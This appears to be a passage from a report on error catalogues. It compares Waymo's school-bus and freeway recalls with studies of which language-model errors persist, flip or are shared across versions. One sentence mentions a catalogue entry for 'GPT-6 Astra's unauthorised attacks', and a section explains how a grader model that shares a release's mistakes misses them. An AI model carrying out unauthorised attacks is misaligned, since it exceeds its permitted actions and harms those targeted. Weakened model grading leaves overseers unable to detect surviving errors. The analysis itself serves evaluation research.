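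Austin's figures avoid some of these problems because they come from one district with the same cameras. The district recorded 19 cases in about 12 weeks up to 14 November and four in the next seven school weeks or so, compared with the ten or eleven expected at the earlier rate. If the true rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. The drop is moderate evidence that the cars improved, but the four later cases show that they still passed buses.

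Waymo's statement about citations is consistent with this account but is weaker evidence than it seems. NHTSA's majority and Waymo's clean record since March could both be correct if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. But the months since March include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, especially where buses have no cameras. Even if the cars did stop passing buses in March, a later release might have fixed the problem, rather than the November hotfix.

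### Whether the incidents share a cause

NHTSA's count also covers more than the fault behind Waymo's recall. In its letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked about every alleged case of a car passing a school bus that had its stop arm out or was loading, unloading or about to do either. The recall concerned cars that drove on because of one wrong priority. Waymo attributed 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone recorded 19 cases by that date. At least seven of the Austin cases must have had another cause or one that Waymo had not yet established.

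The Atlanta case that prompted NHTSA's first investigation may be an example. It happened on 22 September, the same day as the first case in the recall report, but the descriptions differ. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the car came from a side street on the bus's right, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and past its left side while students were getting off. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was blocking a driveway and that its lights and stop sign were not visible from there. If so, changing the order of priorities would not have helped, because the signals were out of the car's view.

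Some cars may also have passed stopped school buses before August. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city "since May", the latest on 11 November. This suggests at least one happened in May, three months before the release, but the article doesn't list the dates. In the videos, cars crossed a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus. In the other videos, they slowed or stopped briefly and then continued, which is closer to the recalled fault.

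Waymo said its engineers investigated "increased rates" of passing, which also implies that the earlier rate was not zero. NHTSA had judged earlier incidents highly likely, given how far the cars had driven. Austin's footage can't confirm or rule out earlier incidents, because the published cases begin on 19 August, the first day of school.

An early case in Atlanta would not contradict Waymo's account of the regression, because the older software may have passed buses in some situations but waited correctly in those where the August release drove on. A catalogue needs a separate entry for each situation, as it does for GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, so that it can show a new error next to an older one.

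Waymo could replay each later incident on its current software. If the software drives past the bus again, replaying the incident on two earlier releases would narrow down the possible causes.

| Release before August 2025 | August 2025 release | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Drives on | The hotfix missed part of the regression |
| Waits | Waits | The hotfix or a later release introduced a new error |
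| Drives on | Drives on | The fault is older than the August release |
| Drives on | Waits | An old fault has returned |

NHTSA asked Waymo for much of what an investigator would need, including the exact software version in each incident, the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, and any part remote assistance played. The role of remote assistance matters because a replay can't explain a case like the one on 12 January, when the outcome depended on a person's answer.

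### Two faults that came to light late

In 2026 Waymo filed two recalls for faults that had apparently been in its software for years. The table compares them with the school bus recall, using the dates in Waymo's reports.

| | School buses (25E084) | Flooded roads (26E026) | Freeway construction (26E035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of affected software | 20 August 2025 | 17 March 2022 | 17 March 2022 |
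| End of affected software | 5 November 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 19 May 2026 |
| First event in the report | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| First remedy | Hotfix | Limits on where and when cars drive | Limits on freeway driving, then new software |

The flooding recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction made the error less likely but did not remove it from the software, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed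 the report in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

Waymo diagnosed the construction fault only after several events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had installed new software on every car capable of driverless operation.

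This fault resembles the school bus fault because both involved a wrong order of priorities. Waymo identified a release that had changed the behaviour around school buses, but for the freeway fault it listed every release since March 2022. The flooding recall has the same starting date, which suggests that the date marks the start of a software generation rather than a particular change that caused either fault.

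The freeway fault stayed hidden partly because Waymo's driverless cars had seldom driven on freeways, so they had few chances to enter a construction zone there. Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides only in November 2025, as Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Deep water on a fast road is also rare in most of the places where Waymo had driven its first 100 million miles.

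A regression suite can't be expected to find such faults, because there may be no earlier release that handled these cases correctly. Developers have to write new tests when they take the cars to new kinds of road or weather. When a fault is discovered late, someone also has to add it to the catalogue's records of all the affected releases, whereas a regression adds an error to the record of only one. This needs some caution, since Waymo may have listed releases back to 2022 without testing each one. If an old release turned out to handle the same construction zone correctly, the fault would be a regression.

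The freeway repair either did not last or did not cover enough situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing repeated entries into construction zones after the company's earlier corrections. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

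The public record does not show whether the June software had never prevented the kind of failure seen in the cars near Burlingame, or whether it had and a later release reintroduced the failure. California will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

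## 2024–2026: Which errors last from one model version to the next

Researchers can more easily check whether an old error has returned in a language model than in a fleet of cars, because they can ask two versions of the model the same question as often as they like. They need to repeat the question because a model may answer it correctly one time and wrongly the next.

### Flips that happen by chance

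Suppose the old and new versions of a model each answer a question correctly 60% of the time. A researcher who runs each version once will see a negative flip with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, and a positive flip just as often, although nothing has changed. On 1,000 such questions, the comparison would show about 240 negative flips and 240 positive flips. The old version would have answered about 600 questions correctly, so the negative flip rate would appear to be 40%.

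Much of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how readily a model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely token, but two runs can still differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect which token is most likely. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.1 model 25,282 test questions twice with the same command, and the score changed on 1.3% of them. When they used different hardware or serving software, it changed on up to 2.8%.

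These figures imply that between 1.5% and 3.2% of the model's correct answers became wrong even though the model had not changed. On a similar test, a negative flip rate below about 3% is therefore weak evidence that an update made the model worse at anything.

### Testing whether a model became worse

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, wanted to check copies of a model that engineers had compressed or otherwise altered to run more cheaply. Their test ignores every question on which the two versions have the same score. If b is the number of negative flips and c the number of positive ones, and the versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of seeing at least b negative flips is then the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a coin:

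P = [C(b + c, b) + C(b + c, b + 1) + … + C(b + c, b + c)] / 2^(b + c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A small P is evidence of a decline. The idea goes back to a test that the statistician McNemar published in 1947.

The 100-item example from the first section had 6 negative and 11 positive flips, so it gives no sign of a decline. It does not firmly establish an improvement either, because two equally good versions would produce at least 11 positive flips out of 17 about 17% of the time.

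The test can detect very small losses in accuracy when there are thousands of questions. One way of saving memory reduced the Llama model's accuracy by only 0.79 points, with roughly 1,240 negative flips and 1,040 positive flips. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 50,000 comparisons. Another compressed copy had almost as many flips (8.7% of questions, versus 9.0%) but no loss of accuracy, so the number of flips alone does not show whether accuracy fell.

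Like average accuracy, the test can hide regressions. A release with 1,000 regressions and 1,000 repairs would pass it easily.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend saving time by removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with a little randomness on 12,032 questions, and 5,604 got the same score every time. Dropping those nearly halved the test and still kept 86% to 89% of the flips that compression caused. But compression changes a model only slightly. Trimming a regression suite this way before a real update is riskier, because most of the regressions that Ma and colleagues found were on comments where repeated runs had all agreed.

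### Testing whether a single answer changed

To find out which questions changed, a researcher has to ask each one several times. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology, where therapists use the reliable change index to judge whether a patient's new score differs from the old one by more than the error of the questionnaire. Cacioli put a test question in the place of the patient:

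RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S, with S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²) and SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

Here p is the share of runs in which a version answers the question correctly, and SD is the standard deviation of these shares across all questions. The reliability r measures how closely the two halves of a version's runs agree. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. For the Llama models in the study, S was 0.085, so a question that fell from 90% correct answers to 50% would have an index of −0.4 / 0.085, or −4.7.

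Cacioli asked each model 2,000 questions, ten times each. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics.

| Update | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably improved (%) | No reliable change (%) | Reliably deteriorated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 | 11.0 | 78.7 | 10.3 |
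| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 | 15.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |

The percentages for Llama correspond to 426 changed questions, although the paper gives 591 elsewhere. The Qwen figures are consistent throughout.

A bigger problem is that the index applies the same threshold to every question. The models got most questions right every time or wrong every time, so the typical measurement error is small and a difference of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions answer a question correctly 60% of the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli considers the threshold cautious because setting it separately for easy and hard questions produced even more changes, but some of the smaller changes must still be noise.

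Among the 560 Qwen questions with a reliable change, the share of correct answers shifted by a median of 90 percentage points. At least 280 of the 2,000 questions (14%) therefore went from being answered almost always correctly to almost always incorrectly, or the reverse.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many changes would appear by chance. Qwen's 254 deteriorations were below the shuffling's upper limit of 299. Swapping the labels on a question reverses the direction of a change but leaves its size alone, and 299 is about the limit one would get by tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes. The check therefore seems to test whether one direction outnumbered the other, rather than whether the changes were real.

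For Llama, Cacioli compared the index with the usual method of running each version once at temperature zero. The single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) had no reliable change. They also missed 179 of the 425 questions (42%) that had a reliable change. With a stricter threshold, the share of false alarms would probably be higher and the share of missed changes lower. Xu and Wu's counts for newer OpenAI models are more reliable because they come from 50 runs per question.

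### How many errors survive an update

Sheng and Lu ran each version once, so their counts are noisy, but they covered more updates and more kinds of task. The table gives the negative flip rate for the five main updates they studied, with the number of flips in brackets. GPQA tests graduate-level science, MATH tests competition mathematics, and MBPP tests programming.

| Test | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
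|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 27% (274) | 29% (365) | 29% (277) | 28% (234) | 25% (217) |
| GPQA | 45% (61) | 41% (61) | 29% (40) | 30% (38) | 47% (60) |
| GSM8K | 4% (45) | 3% (31) | 8% (85) | 24% (132) | 5% (32) |
| MATH | 6% (152) | 5% (180) | 20% (228) | 55% (248) | 18% (115) |
| HumanEval | 10% (12) | 12% (15) | 20% (17) | 23% (10) | 25% (17) |
| MBPP | 12% (29) | 14% (40) | 10% (26) | 14% (17) | 13% (24) |

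The researchers treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger that the old one had few correct answers that the update could turn into errors.

Cacioli studied two of these updates. For both, Cacioli's reliable deteriorations equal 28% of the average number of correct answers, close to the 29% that Sheng and Lu found on MMLU-Pro with single runs. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different samples of questions and different settings, but it suggests that chance is not the main source of the flips on this test.

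Some of the other rates are less alarming than they look. The models' accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If both versions guess, three quarters of the old version's right answers turn wrong without any loss of knowledge. On GSM8K, by contrast, Qwen 2.5 solved about nine in ten problems, and Qwen 3 failed fewer than 3% of those. Rounding errors alone caused a loss of about that size in Kübler and colleagues' reruns.

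The same data show how long a list of errors stays accurate. Sheng and Lu used 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions for each update and reported the change in accuracy, from which the remaining cells of the flip table can be calculated.

| Update | Old version's errors | Still wrong in the new version (%) | New version's errors missing from the old list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 2,001 | 74 | 16 |
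| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 1,755 | 76 | 22 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 2,049 | 87 | 13 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 2,174 | 87 | 11 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 2,120 | 70 | 13 |

Between 70% and 87% of the errors survived a single update, if a question counts as the same error even when the model gives a different wrong answer. The two Qwen updates spanned ten months, from June 2024 to April 2025. If errors survived each update independently, 56% would have lasted through both. The true share is probably higher, because an error that has survived one update is likely to be hard to fix. By comparison, Bell and Williams left most of HEART's multipliers unchanged after thirty years.

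Errors also seem to last longer when the model is weak. These small models failed more than half of the MMLU-Pro questions, many of which were too hard for either version. On GSM8K, the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3 fixed more than half of the old errors, and more than a third of the new version's errors were on problems the old one had solved. When a model makes few errors, the next version has few to repeat, so a list of them may go out of date faster.

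### Trying to predict the flips

Sheng and Lu mainly aimed to predict regressions from measurements a developer can take while the models run. Some of these involve only one version, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two, such as how much higher a probability the new version assigns to its own answer than the old version does. Sheng and Lu scored each measurement by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen regression as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

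No measurement worked best on every task. The new version's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro but 0.42 to 0.80 on HumanEval. Comparing the two versions helped most often with code and difficult mathematics. This may be because a program can fail at any line and still look fluent, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends on one decision.

These scores also depend on the developer knowing which answers the old version got right. Without that knowledge, the new version's confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63 on MMLU-Pro, because a model's confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong.

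A developer choosing regression tests before the new version exists can only use the old version's confidence. Low confidence identified later regressions fairly well on MMLU-Pro (0.74 to 0.84) but hardly at all on HumanEval (0.44 to 0.64), where regressions often occurred on programs the old version had written with high confidence.

Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In three trials, they caught 29% to 40% of the regressions using the better measurement. But the old version also failed on some questions that the new one would have answered correctly, so accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by three solved problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the measurements after seeing the results, so even that gain may not repeat.

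These small models ran without a reasoning phase, and on the multiple-choice tests they had to answer immediately. Larger models that reason before answering may fail fewer of the tasks their previous versions got right, or different ones, although the newer OpenAI models in Xu and Wu's tests still failed some.

### Errors that follow from how models learn

The kinds of error a model makes may be easier to predict than the individual errors. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict them from how language models are trained. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of text from the internet. The researchers expected this to affect its performance even on tasks with a single right answer that doesn't depend on how common a piece of text is. They predicted that a model would do better when the task is familiar, when the correct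 output is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, and the results matched the predictions. Some of the results for GPT-4 follow. Pig Latin is a children's game that rearranges the sounds of English words. The ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, common or likely case (%) | Accuracy, rare or unlikely case (%) |
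|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | Correct output | 51 | 13 |
| Reversing a list of words | Correct output | 97 | 53 |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the game | 42 | 23 |
| Encoding a cipher | Input | 21 | 11 |

In one example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which appears all over the internet. It failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. In another, when asked to decode a sentence about something that had not been planned from the beginning, it produced a fluent sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

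*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) traces the prediction to a Bayesian analysis, in which a model's answer depends on both how well each possible answer fits the input and how likely that answer is as text. Suppose an odd string of words fits the letters of a cipher 5 times better than an ordinary sentence does, but the ordinary sentence is 100 times more likely to appear in writing. The ordinary sentence is then 20 times more probable as the answer. A model that could decode the letters with certainty would not need to rely on which text is more likely, so the effect should shrink as models improve.

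OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, offered a test of this. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the earlier study with a preview version. The model did far better, but its accuracy at decoding the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. GPT-4's error rate had been not quite twice as high for unlikely messages as for likely ones (87% against 49%). For o1, it was more than six times as high (53% against 8%), so knowing that unlikely messages cause errors had become more useful for deciding which answers to check.

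Familiarity with the task mattered much less than before. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions. The researchers suspected that these tests had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. In one, every word in a list began with the letter i, and o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. o1 also wrote more hidden reasoning for some rare versions. For example, it wrote far more when forming a word from the second letters of other words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was at least 99.9% on both.

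This is good evidence that a kind of error can persist after a large change in training, but it covers only the step from GPT-4 to o1. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on the much stronger reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and the effect may by now be too weak to matter for tasks this simple.

### Errors that different models share

If a kind of error comes from something that all developers do, it should appear in models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and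 13%.

Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of theirs, though the two have no publicly known connection. Across all pairs on the larger leaderboard, having the same developer or the same basic design each raised agreement by about 7 points. Accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones, even across companies. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found that wrong answers were systematic enough to sort models into families.

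Comparing models of different accuracy needs some care, because two very accurate models will be right on the same questions most of the time whatever causes their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

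Agreement here is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. In the 100-item example from the first section, it was 74 + 9 = 83%. Two unrelated models with accuracies of 80% and 85% would agree on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%. The consistency is therefore (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.41, where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means the errors fall on exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to include the probability a model assigns to each option. Across 130 models, they found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even though they compared only models from different developers.

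Both studies compared different models, not successive versions of one model, so they are only indirect evidence that errors persist across updates. If the more accurate models from several companies converge on the same mistakes, the next model from any of them will probably make many of those mistakes too, and changing provider will not avoid them. Some of the agreement may also come from faults in the tests. When an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer, which the key marks as an error, and they will do so more often as they improve.

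Shared errors also make updates harder to check. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, and a grader that makes the same mistake as the new release will mark that mistake correct. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% and the Llama model 51%. A developer who relied on such a grader could miss the errors that had survived from earlier versions.

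### Errors that disappeared

Some kinds of error have disappeared almost at once. Psychologists use trick questions to test whether people think before they answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) found in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* that GPT-3 made mistakes strikingly similar to people's, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 avoided them.

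A catalogue of errors from the time of GPT-3 might reasonably have listed this as a general weakness, with an explanation that sounded convincing because it was familiar from people. The entry would have been out of date by the next major release. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) examines what changed, using the same kinds of question. ChatGPT usually worked through the problem in writing, but it still answered the great majority correctly when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning. According to the paper, ChatGPT had probably seen enough similar questions in training to answer them directly.

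If that is right, the questions may have stopped revealing a weakness that partly remained. A model that has learned the bat-and-ball problem can still give an intuitive but wrong answer to a problem in an unfamiliar form. McCoy and colleagues faced the same difficulty with o1, so they made their tests harder.

The two cases also differ in what the researchers meant by a cause. McCoy and colleagues started from the fact that developers had trained the model to predict text, and the effect weakened when OpenAI added a different kind of training. "Human-like intuition" describes how the mistakes look. Such mistakes have a lifelong cause in people, but nothing in GPT-3's training gave a reason to expect them in its successors.

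### Recording causes or examples

An error catalogue can list examples, such as a message that GPT-4 fails to decode, or causes, such as a bias towards likely text. None of these studies listed both for one release and checked them against the next, so there is only indirect evidence about which kind of list stays accurate longer.

A list of questions the old version got wrong is precise and easy to run again, and on MMLU-Pro the new version still got most of them wrong. But the list misses new errors on questions the old version got right, and it carries over poorly to other models. In Cacioli's study, how a question's result changed in the Llama update was almost unrelated to how it changed in the Qwen update (a correlation of 0.11).

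An entry about a cause can help predict errors that nobody has seen yet. McCoy and colleagues, for example, made the sorting task harder and found the weakness they expected in o1. Developers also know to check the entry again when they change the training. But its numbers go out of date quickly, and GPT-4's 13% accuracy on unlikely messages would have been a very poor estimate for o1. The entry also can't show whether a model will get a particular case wrong, since o1 still decoded nearly half of the least likely messages correctly.

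Sorting errors by subject does not replace knowing their cause. In Cacioli's comparison, Llama 3.1 had more deteriorations than improvements in physics but improved on balance in the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse on balance only in law. A user who had learned from Llama that updates harm performance in physics would have been wrong about Qwen.

Waymo's recalls show that recording the causes of errors can both help and mislead engineers. An entry that traced the school bus fault to wrong priorities could have prompted them to test other places where a car must not proceed, such as freeway construction zones. But the same entry would have looked closed after the hotfix, even though the cars still sometimes passed stopped school buses, in at least one case for a different reason.

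A developer could compare the two kinds of catalogue with fairly little effort. One team would list the test questions a model failed, and another would list the suspected causes of its errors and the conditions in which each cause should produce them. After the next release, both teams would predict the new model's errors on a fresh set of questions, with enough runs per question to rule out chance. Fresh questions would test whether each catalogue can predict errors beyond the old examples.
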